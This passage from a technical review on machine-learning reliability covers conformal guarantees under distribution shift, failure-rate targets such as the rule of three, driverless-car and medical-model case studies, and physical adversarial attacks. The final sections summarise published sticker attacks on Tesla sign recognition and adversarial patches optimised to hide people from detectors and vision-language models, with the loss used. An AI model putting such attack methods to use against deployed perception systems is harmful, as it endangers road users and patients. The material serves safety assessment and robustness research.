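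The guarantee requires the data to be exchangeable, which means that the order of the 100 examples carries no information about them. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition, but 99 examples from one hospital followed by one from another generally do not. If the second hospital's images are harder to classify, the new example's score tends to be high, and coverage (the share of sets that contain the correct label) can fall to any level. Even without a shift, the guarantee applies only to average coverage, which can be 90% when coverage is 95% for nine-tenths of patients and 45% for the rest.

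If engineers know how the inputs have shifted, they can correct the threshold. Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019 how to do this for a covariate shift, by weighting each calibration score by q(x)/p(x), the ratio of the input's probability in use to its probability in calibration. Suppose 9 of 99 calibration images were taken at night, but half the images in use will be. Each night image then gets a weight of 5.5 and each day image 0.55. The weighted sample is only about as informative as 33 equally weighted images. A new night image also gets a weight of 5.5, which is over 5% of the total, so to guarantee 95% coverage the method has to return every possible label for night images. A kind of image absent from the calibration data has an infinite ratio, so weighting cannot correct for it.

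If the shift is unknown but limited in size, engineers can aim for higher coverage than they need. When the total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to any event, is at most 0.05, coverage falls by at most 5 percentage points, so a target of 95% guarantees at least 90%. Another approach adjusts the threshold after each mistake in service. This controls the long-run error rate even under arbitrary shifts, but it requires the correct answers soon after the predictions, and a mistake may already have caused harm by then.

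### Medical summaries outside the guarantee

In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a user applies such thresholds to new data without correction. Their system checks medical summaries written by a language model. It marks summary sentences that the source may not support and shows the clinician source sentences that look important but seem to be missing from the summary. A related method, conformal risk control, sets the threshold for unsupported sentences. A series of statistical tests sets the thresholds for omissions, so that on average at most 15% of a document's true omissions remain hidden, with 95% confidence. Both guarantees require calibration documents that represent those in use.

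Bedi and colleagues set the omission thresholds on each of five datasets and then tested them on all five. These are the average percentages of true omissions that stayed hidden:

| Thresholds set on | Doctor–patient conversations | Hospital stays | Chest X-rays | Discharge records | Research articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor–patient conversations | 5.2 | 5.2 | 0.4 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| Hospital stays | 7.9 | 10.3 | 0.4 | 6.5 | 6.7 |
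| Chest X-rays | 10.4 | 5.9 | 2.1 | 5.7 | 11.1 |
| Discharge records | 9.5 | 15.5 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 7.9 |
| Research articles | 8.3 | 11.6 | 0.4 | 7.1 | 7.4 |

In 19 of the 20 transfers to a different dataset, the result stayed within the 15% limit, and the other reached 15.5%. The formal guarantee covers none of the 20. Bedi and colleagues attribute the good results to cautious thresholds, which left only 2% to 10% hidden on the data they were set on. This caution gives clinicians more to read. On the three datasets with the longest documents, the system shows them 62% to 72% of the source sentences. Four of the transfers were also easy, because chest X-ray reports average only eight sentences and the transferred thresholds hid almost nothing there. These results are encouraging for the five datasets, but they do not mean that a transfer to a sixth has a 95% chance of success.

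Two other tests gave worse results. When Bedi and colleagues set the threshold for unsupported sentences on short discharge records and tested it on long ones, 17.5% of documents contained an unsupported sentence that the system had not marked, compared with 12.7% when the records were split at random. A longer summary has more sentences that could be wrong. The main results also depend on GPT-5's labels for omissions. On 15 doctor–patient conversations, the share of omissions left hidden was 3.3% by GPT-5's labels, 6.7% by one clinician's and 21.0% by another's. The sample is tiny, but it shows how a guarantee can fail on the same documents when only the standard of correctness changes.

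### The choice of shift set

The main objection to all these guarantees is that they depend on assumptions about the size and shape of the shift. A bound for every distribution within 0.1 of P is of little use if nobody knows whether next winter's data will be within that distance. Li and colleagues concede that reliable learning under arbitrary unknown shifts is usually impossible.

The distance between the training and deployment distributions can be estimated from unlabelled data collected at the new site. This is easy with a single input variable, but with d variables, for d above 2, the error of the usual estimate can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/d), where n is the number of samples. Halving the error may then take 2^d times as much data, which is 32 times for the five inputs of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks and about 10^925 times for a small colour image. Real images vary in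 far fewer ways than they have pixels, so the true requirement is lower, but no one can certify it without further assumptions. Unlabelled data also cannot be used to detect a change in the correct answers.

Engineers can instead treat the ambiguity set as a design requirement, much as they specify the wind load for a bridge. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) recommends this approach for AI systems that run operations such as logistics or power grids. It proposes testing each decision rule against the worst case in a stated set, which lets others review the assumption. But bridge engineers have long records of wind speeds, while for most perception systems there are no comparable records of how much the data shift from year to year.

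A developer can also report the guaranteed accuracy for every size of shift instead of choosing one. With noise of scale 0.5 and 80% accuracy on familiar data, Kumar and colleagues' bound guarantees accuracy above 70% for shifts that move inputs by up to about 0.126 on average. The assessor then only has to judge whether the shift will be smaller than that. The objection about shape remains, because the figure still depends on what the distance measures.

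For medical summaries, Bedi and colleagues recommend recalibrating the thresholds at each new site. Their omission method needs at least 19 labelled documents, and with 50 to 100, clinicians must read nearly the same amount of text as with the full calibration set. Where so few labelled documents are enough, fresh local data are better evidence than a bound based on a guess about the shift. These data support claims only about the site and period they come from, so someone still has to notice when the data change again.

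The objection is therefore strongest for distances between pixels, which do not correspond to anything an engineer can measure in the world, and much weaker where the set describes a known mixture of patient groups, the colour of the lighting or the range of a sensor. An assessor can check these assumptions against records or instruments, and should rely on a guarantee only as far as that check supports it.

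## From benchmark accuracy to an acceptable failure rate

Benchmarks measure the share of test inputs that a model gets wrong, while safety engineers usually limit the number of dangerous failures per hour of operation. An image classifier that is 99% accurate and processes ten images a second makes about 360 mistakes an hour. Civil aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

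### Failure-rate targets

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes the aviation target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour as probably the most frequently quoted requirement of its kind. The target is less extreme than it sounds, because in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, a given critical system would still have about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. The target excludes software faults, and DO-178C, aviation's software guideline, warns that engineers cannot quantify the likelihood of software errors as they do for random hardware failures.

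IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). It limits failures per hour for functions that run continuously and failures per use for rarely used functions, such as an emergency shutdown. In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) compared the error rates of image classifiers with these limits. The best ImageNet models of the time had a top-1 accuracy in the high 80s (per cent), so they failed on more than one image in ten, which exceeds the per-use limit for even the lowest level. The gap is much wider in continuous operation. At ten images a second, a classifier would need an accuracy of 99.999997% to meet even aviation's loosest limit of one failure in a thousand hours.

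Accuracy has improved only a little since then. CoCa, a Google model from 2022, reached 91.0% on ImageNet. The benchmark could not confirm a very low error rate, because about 6% of its validation labels are wrong, according to a 2021 estimate by Curtis Northcutt and colleagues.

### The rule of three

Even a perfect score on flawless labels leaves room for errors. If a model gets each input wrong with probability p, the chance that it gets n independent inputs right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

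(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. A model that makes no errors on 10,000 test images could therefore have an error rate of 3 in 10,000. At ten images a second, that would be about 11 errors an hour. For the flight target, the rule requires three billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years for one aircraft.

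These are the requirements for the four levels of IEC 61508:

| Level | Limit per hour, continuous use | Failure-free hours needed | Limit per use, occasional use | Failure-free uses needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 10⁻¹ | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 10⁻² | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 10⁻³ | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 |

Engineers can realistically test a function that runs only occasionally, because they can simulate 30,000 emergencies. Ashmore (2014) similarly argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that quantifying software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in every case. The standard's advice is harder to follow for functions in continuous use. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends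 probabilistic testing for validating SIL 4 systems, but also recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability that way is difficult.

### From wrong frames to accidents

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but consecutive video frames show nearly the same scene. If each scene lasts ten seconds and the model is either right or wrong throughout, 10,000 frames recorded at ten per second amount to 100 independent tests. The upper bound on the failure rate then rises from 0.03% to 3%.

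Errors cluster for the same reason. Eleven errors in an hour could be eleven isolated mistakes that the model corrects in the next frame, or one second in which it fails to detect a pedestrian.

A wrong classification causes an accident only if the object matters, the error lasts long enough to affect the car's behaviour, and other sensors and road users fail to prevent the collision. Suppose a model misses a pedestrian in one frame out of a thousand, and the car hits the pedestrian only after ten misses in a row. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing any given ten frames in a row is 10⁻³⁰. If they all come from the one pedestrian in a thousand whose unusual coat makes the model miss them in every frame, the chance is 1 in 1,000. Both cases give the same accuracy per frame, so engineers have to count missed pedestrians as well as wrong frames.

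Lohn likewise points out that integrity levels apply to whole functions, which can be more reliable than their components if the components fail independently. Image classifiers already outperform people on ImageNet, and critical systems tolerate fallible people because engineers spent a century designing those systems around them. A high error rate in a classifier therefore doesn't rule out a safe system, but someone has to show how the rest of the system makes up for the errors.

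### Why testing alone cannot reach the strictest targets

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that may fail in at most one of a billion ten-hour missions. Such a system would run on average for about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. If the software handles ten inputs a second, the probability of failure per input must be no more than 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

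They also tried to shorten the testing with a reliability growth model, which extrapolates from how the failure rate falls as engineers fix bugs. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. According to the fitted curve, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Writing several versions of the program doesn't solve the problem either, because nobody can test whether they fail independently at such low rates. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it.

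Their calculation gives shorter testing times for systems that receive inputs infrequently. If a system receives one input a day and engineers can test an input in a tenth of a second, the expected testing time for the same target falls to 1.3 years. Image classifiers can also process stored pictures much faster than a camera produces them, but each test needs a correct answer for comparison. To support a claimed failure rate of even one per thousand hours at ten images a second, an assessor would need the classifier to make no errors on about 108 million independent, correctly labelled images.

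Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with a prior belief. For an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate, the probability that a system will run for another t hours after t₀ failure-free hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure thus has an even chance of running for another thousand. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours requires either a billion hours of such evidence or a very strong prior belief that the system is reliable. The developer's record seldom justifies such a belief. Even if a development method has succeeded in all ten earlier projects, the same kind of reasoning gives only an 11 in 12 chance that it will succeed in the next.

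They add that reliability always refers to use in a particular environment, so the tests must be statistically representative of the inputs in service. For a learned model, 3/n therefore bounds the error rate on the test distribution P, but not on a shifted distribution Q.

### What driverless mileage supports

Road deaths are much more common than catastrophic aircraft failures, but still too rare for a small test fleet to measure. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, used the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

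Real fleets will not be perfect, so the requirement is usually larger. If autonomous cars had a death rate 20% below the human rate, they would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a comparable claim about injuries requires only 3.9 million failure-free miles. Lorenzo Strigini, quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), considers the argument right when failure-free mileage is the only evidence, and points out that it assumes neither the system nor its use changes.

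Fleets have since become much larger. Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, about 100 million more than six months earlier. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has made an independent comparison for 2021 to 2024, in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The rates below are per million miles. Smart Cities Dive gives those for the IIHS study, and the others come from Waymo:

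| Type of crash | Human drivers | Waymo | Difference | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious enough to report to police | 4.06 | 1.28 | −68% | IIHS |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | −82% | Waymo |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | −82% | Waymo |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | −95% | Waymo |

The last row implies about 3 crashes where the human benchmark predicts about 58. With 3 events, a 95% interval for the expected number runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so chance alone cannot explain the difference. But Waymo combines serious injuries with deaths because, it says, it has too few miles to compare deaths alone. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have about three deaths over the same distance. By the rule of three, even a fleet with no deaths over that distance could only just show that it does no worse than human drivers.

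The choice of benchmark affects these results. Nationally, there are 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 vehicles involved in crashes, since most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A fleet has to compare its crash rate with the vehicle figure, or it will look almost twice as dangerous as equally good human drivers. Waymo also raises the injury-crash rate for human drivers to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report. Without that correction, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

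The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) lists two limits of the IIHS study. The cars did not use freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen, and they often drove empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in its cars, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by as much as injury crashes. This answers the second point well, but the claim still applies only to surface streets.

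*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is a peer-reviewed version of Waymo's analysis, covering 56.7 million miles. Together with the independent study, it is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had fewer crashes than average human drivers on the same kinds of street in the same cities. The mileage does not support the same claim for snow, freeways or a new software release. Waymo combines data from all its past releases to get enough mileage, and relies on its safety case to approve new ones. Littlewood and Strigini explain that old mileage cannot settle whether a new release is safe, because a repair can introduce a new fault and there is no limit to how much worse that fault could make the system.

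Small samples support much weaker conclusions. TechSpot reports that the IIHS study found Waymo's crash rate slightly higher than human drivers' in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles. Waymo had driven over 21 million miles there by June 2026 and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. According to Electrek, Tesla had driven only 380,000 miles without supervision when the IIHS study came out. Even with no crashes, that distance would give an upper bound of 7.9 crashes per million miles, about twice the human rate for crashes worth reporting.

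### Ways to need less testing

Conservative Bayesian inference uses prior evidence but requires an expert to state only part of their belief about the failure rate. It assumes the worst about the rest. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) provides a formal basis for this reasoning. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system fails in less than one use in 100,000. In the worst case consistent with this belief, there is a 1% chance that the system always fails, so the overall probability of failure per use is about 1%.

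Failure-free operation then helps a lot, because a system that always fails would have failed already. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a component has no faults and has no other opinion about its reliability. After n failure-free hours, the probability of a failure in the next hour is at most about 0.04/n, compared with 1/n for an observer without a prior opinion. Reaching one in a billion therefore takes about 39 million failure-free hours instead of a billion. Being 90% sure of no faults might be reasonable for a small controller that engineers have verified against a full specification, but it is indefensible for an image classifier with known errors.

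Rare-event simulation makes failures more frequent in testing and then corrects the estimated failure rate for the increase. One version, called splitting, divides a rare failure into more common stages. Suppose a simulated car gets dangerously close to another in one run out of ten, then closer still in one out of ten of those, and so on through six stages to a collision. The probability of a collision is then 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Engineers save the states that reach each stage and restart the simulation from them. Under ideal conditions, 1,000 runs per stage estimate the probability with a relative standard error of about 23%. Ordinary simulation would need about 18 million full runs to be as precise.

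The gains in practice can be smaller. Matthew O'Kelly and colleagues reported in 2018 that a related method evaluated a highway-driving system 2 to 20 times faster than ordinary sampling. Splitting also needs a warning sign that leads towards the failure, such as a shrinking gap, so it does badly on sudden failures, much as a gradient attack does badly where the loss is flat. The result is also a probability within the simulator, so it is affected by any mistake in the simulator about how often pedestrians step into the road or how the camera responds to glare.

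Operational-profile models combine evidence about local robustness with the frequency of each kind of input. Xingyu Zhao and colleagues proposed one for neural networks in 2021. It divides the input space into small cells, in each of which all inputs should have the same label, and estimates

probability of error = Σᵢ wᵢ · λᵢ

Here wᵢ is the probability that an input in service falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the probability that the model gets an input from that cell wrong. λᵢ is zero for a cell where a certificate covers every input and the answer is correct. Engineers therefore have a reason to test or verify the cells that contribute most to the total, instead of treating every test image as equally important.

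An invented example with three large regions shows how much the weights matter:

| Conditions | Share of inputs | Error rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 1 in a million | 0.0000009 |
| Rain | 9.9% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0000099 |
| Snow | 0.1% | 1 in 20 | 0.00005 |

The total is about 6 errors in 100,000 inputs, and snow causes over 80% of them. If snow made up 5% of the inputs, the total would be over 40 times as high, even with the same model. For images, there are far too many cells to examine, and estimating their frequencies is as difficult as measuring the size of a distribution shift. The method is therefore most useful where records show how often each condition occurs.

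### Underspecification

These methods assess one trained model, but developers retrain models often. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues showed in 2020 why a new model with the same test score may not be as reliable. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. These models have the same R(P) but different R(Q), and the developer can't tell from the usual test which one they have.

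"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" describes 50 copies of the same ImageNet network that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Their accuracy on the standard test set averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On pixelated images it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, about 24 times as large. Models that detect eye disease from retinal photographs showed the same pattern. They performed almost equally on images from familiar cameras but differed more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

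On ObjectNet, the collection of objects in unusual settings, the ImageNet networks differed by only about 0.2 points. This agrees with Taori and colleagues' finding that standard accuracy largely predicts accuracy on new photographs. Underspecification therefore matters much more under some shifts than others, so developers have to test for the shifts they expect. They also have to repeat those tests after retraining, even if the code, data and benchmark score are unchanged.

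### How an attacker changes the arithmetic

All these failure rates apply only when inputs arrive without regard to whether the model will fail on them. An attacker looks for an input that makes the model fail, however rare, and can then use it repeatedly, as happened with the ring strategy against KataGo.

If an attacker controls a share a of the inputs and succeeds on a share s of those, the overall error rate is

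(1 − a) · p + a · s

If the system fails on one in a billion ordinary inputs (p) and half of attacks succeed (s), attacks on just one input in a million raise the overall failure rate to about 5 in ten million, roughly 500 times as high. Making accidental errors ten times rarer would hardly change that total. Ordinary testing cannot estimate the share of inputs that are attacks (a), because it depends on what people choose to do and may jump as soon as someone publishes a working attack.

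The failures also stop being independent across a fleet. Lohn observes that differences between human operators give some protection against failures that affect them all at once. Cars running the same model share its errors, so a sign that fools one may fool every other car that passes it. An assessor should therefore treat a measured failure rate as holding only if nobody has searched for the failures. If strangers can reach the system's inputs, the assessor also needs to know how much effort such a search would take, and how quickly the operator could detect an attack and withdraw the model.

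## Failures of deployed systems, natural and deliberate

Most documented failures of medical and driving systems did not involve an attacker. Investigators and independent researchers usually traced them to use in a new hospital, poor visibility or a software update. Deliberate attacks can also work on such systems, but nearly all the evidence comes from researchers who staged them.

### Chest X-ray models that recognised the hospital

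In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia and tested them on X-rays from hospitals that had supplied none of the training images. They used about 158,000 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random ill patient higher than a random healthy one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

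According to the version in *PLOS Medicine*, a network trained on pooled NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Indiana had only about 40 pneumonia cases, so the Indiana AUC could be off by 0.07 either way, but it would still be below 0.931.

About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH ones, and a network could tell the two sources apart more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate alone gives an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test set. As *PadChest* (2019), which introduced a later X-ray dataset, summarises the finding, the networks adjusted their predictions to each hospital's pneumonia rate instead of relying only on signs of disease. The networks had plenty of clues to the source. Most Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners,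 used for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients.

Zech and colleagues then resampled the data so that both training hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, and the gap between the internal score and the Indiana score disappeared. When they made one hospital's rate ten times the other's, the internal score rose but the Indiana score did not, so a developer who looked only at the internal score would have preferred the worse dataset.

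Adversarial training would probably not have helped. The difference between a portable scan and an ordinary one is visible across the whole image, so changing each pixel by a few intensity levels would not remove it. Group DRO might have helped if engineers had suspected that the hospital mattered and had treated each combination of hospital and diagnosis as a group, because the shortcut fails on healthy Mount Sinai patients and ill NIH patients.

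Zech and colleagues also describe a shortcut that a test at another hospital could miss. Many X-rays of a collapsed lung show the chest drain inserted to treat it, so a model may learn to detect drains. Such a model would score well wherever treated patients are common but fail on the untreated patients who need the diagnosis.

### The Epic sepsis model

The X-ray networks were research models, but hundreds of American hospitals used a sepsis warning model from Epic, a supplier of electronic patient records. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.63 from an independent test on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 67% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, although it raised an alert for 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

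Part of the gap depends on which scores are counted. Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the onset of sepsis. When they included scores from the three hours after onset, the AUC rose to 0.80, close to Epic's figures. By then clinicians have often started ordering tests and treatment, and those orders appear in the records the model uses. A score that rises after the doctor already suspects sepsis can look accurate in a validation study and still be useless as a warning.

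*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* lists external validations of the original model at other hospitals, with AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. Some of that spread may come from the evaluation method, since many studies use only the highest score from each hospital stay, and a longer stay gives the model more chances to produce a high score.

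Epic has since released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. That is an improvement, but results still varied considerably between institutions, and most alerts were still false. Most patients do not have sepsis, so flagging even a small share of those without it produces many false alerts, even when the AUC is good.

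Robustness to small changes in a patient's measurements would do little to solve these problems. Reweighting the data could correct for a different sepsis rate at a new site, but not for differences in when clinicians order tests or what they count as sepsis. The 2026 study recommends that each hospital validate the model locally, which is probably right.

### Tesla's driver assistance in glare, fog and dust

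Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road and takes over when necessary. In mid-2021 Tesla began removing radar from this task and relying on cameras alone. It added a degradation detection system, a runtime monitor meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. In April 2025 Tesla claimed that a new way of processing camera data, "direct photon counting", eliminated the loss of performance in glare.

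The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, has identified nine crashes in reduced visibility involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras' view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla concluded that an updated version of the software that detects these conditions might have affected three of the nine crashes.

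Nobody outside Tesla knows how many miles its customers have driven with FSD in fog or glare, so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate from the nine crashes. The count may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all such crashes consistently.

NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in March 2026. In July, its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla how far away FSD can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare, and which conditions the system cannot recognise. The agency also requested the material behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of camera-only sensing. NHTSA has not concluded that radar would have prevented any of the crashes.

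The investigation, which now covers about 3.2 million vehicles, was still open in October 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). In November, Tesla advertised a new version with "25x better handling of safety critical cases", according to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). An assessor cannot use that number until Tesla publishes the baseline, the definition of a safety-critical case and the test.

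The usual robustness methods would not have addressed this failure, because fog changes pixels by far more than those methods are designed to handle. Adversarial training might have made it worse, as it did in the CIFAR-10 tests. Varied training data could help the cameras' software as long as the image still contains the necessary information. When it doesn't, the car needs another sensor or a monitor that gives the driver time to react.

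### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly stopped for such buses and then drove on too early. Waymo's general safety record was strong. When it announced a recall, Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quoted its claim that it had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers.

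NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a bus and past the students getting off. The fleet was covering about two million miles a week, so the agency judged that earlier incidents were likely.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes move off because its software determined that it was in the bus's way. The failure had little to do with vision. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the release, so neither the feature nor the new prediction method was obviously faulty on its own.

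Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions over about seven weeks. At two million miles a week, that is roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. A test drive of a few thousand miles would almost never expose a fault that rare, but tests consisting only of school-bus stops might expose it quickly.

Waymo updated all 3,067 cars by 17 November 2025. It said the update was sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But incidents continued, and by January 2026 the Austin school district had counted about two dozen, according to Lung and Carlson's *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (2026). Waymo's safety chief still considered its cars better than human drivers around school buses.

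One of the January incidents had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a car that stopped correctly and sent a remote human assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five cars with human drivers passed the same bus. That gives some support to Waymo's comparison with human drivers, but a single bus stop is not enough to estimate rates.

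NHTSA announced a new inquiry on 9 November 2026 into whether the recall had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the reported incidents happened after the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. If that is correct, later changes may have solved the problem, but the claim made in December 2025 was premature.

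Two other recalls in 2026 concerned unusual road conditions. In May, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles that could slow down but not stop for standing water on faster roads (Fox Business, *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*, 2026). In June, it recalled 3,871 vehicles after at least 13 cases of vehicles entering closed construction zones on freeways (Motor1, *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch*, 2026). In both cases, Waymo first narrowed the operational design domain. It tightened its restrictions for bad weather and stopped driving on freeways while it worked on a fix.

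Caution can also cause failures. During a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, robotaxis stopped at dead traffic lights and blocked other cars. They failed at the same time because they all ran the same software.

Certified robustness to pixel changes would not have helped with the August 2025 fault, because the error arose after the cars had detected the bus. A fixed rule against passing an extended stop arm would have been more useful, and engineers could verify that a planner follows it, much as they verified the collision-avoidance networks. The rule would still have failed on 12 January, because the planner would have received wrong information about the bus's signals.

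### Altered signs and tests on commercial cars

A physical attack changes an object in the world without altering the camera or software. The attacker cannot control each pixel, and the change has to work from different distances and angles and in different light. Attackers usually handle this by simulating many random views of the object and optimising the change for its average effect across those views.

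A famous 2018 experiment by Kevin Eykholt and colleagues showed that adversarial examples can work in the physical world. They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and a sign classifier mistook it for a 45 mph speed limit sign in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. But the classifier was a small research network that received images already cropped to the sign. A self-driving car has to find the sign first, records it in many frames, and may have a map that shows it.

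Tests on commercial cars soon followed. In 2019, Tencent's Keen Security Lab placed three small stickers on the road surface, and a Tesla on Autopilot steered towards the oncoming lane. Tesla objected that a driver could override the system at any time. In 2020, researchers at McAfee used a strip of black tape to lengthen the middle bar of the 3 on a 35 mph sign. The camera system in a 2016 Tesla read the sign as 85 mph, and the car began to accelerate under cruise control. Newer versions of the camera system did not misread the sign.

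Ningfei Wang and colleagues published the first large set of such tests on commercial sign recognition in 2025. Some published attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular car, but overall success was much lower than the original papers suggested. One likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. To hide a sign from such a system, an attack has to succeed in every frame. If it works on 90% of frames and the frames are independent, the chance of hiding the sign for 20 frames in a row is only 12%. The same memory makes it easier to create a false sign, because one success may be enough. Under the same assumption, an attack that works on 10% of frames would succeed at least once in 20 frames 88% of the time. Real frames resemble each other, which moves both figures closer to the success rate for a single frame.

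### Adversarial patches on detectors and vision-language models

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and a written request, such as "find the person", and answers in text. Small VLMs can now run on a vehicle or robot in place of an ordinary object detector, returning a bounding box (the rectangle around an object). *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Luo and Yuan, October 2026) compared five such VLMs with six detectors.

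For each model they optimised a square patch that should hide the person wearing it. They minimised

L = L_s + 0.01 · L_nps + 0.01 · L_tv

where L_s measures how strongly the model reports the person, L_nps penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce, and L_tv penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. They trained each patch on 1,324 images, with random rotations of up to 20 degrees and small changes in brightness, then tested it on 331 similar images and on 999 street scenes from Waymo's public dataset.

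Covering part of a person can hide them even without an attack. Liang and colleagues therefore first put a plain grey square in the same place and counted only the images in which the model still found the person. A model found the person if the overlap between its box and the correct box was at least half of the area the two covered together. The figures are percentages of those images:

| Model | Type | Familiar images: no box | Familiar images: misplaced box | Waymo images: no box | Waymo images: misplaced box |
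|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | detector, fixed classes | 72.8 | 5.5 | 81.5 | 4.6 |
| RT-DETRv2 | detector, fixed classes | 53.5 | 8.4 | 61.2 | 19.2 |
| GDINO-Tiny | detector, any description | 49.4 | 14.2 | 8.8 | 53.3 |
| GDINO-Base | detector, any description | 29.9 | 25.0 | 1.4 | 38.9 |
| InternVL3-2B | VLM | 56.7 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 30.8 |
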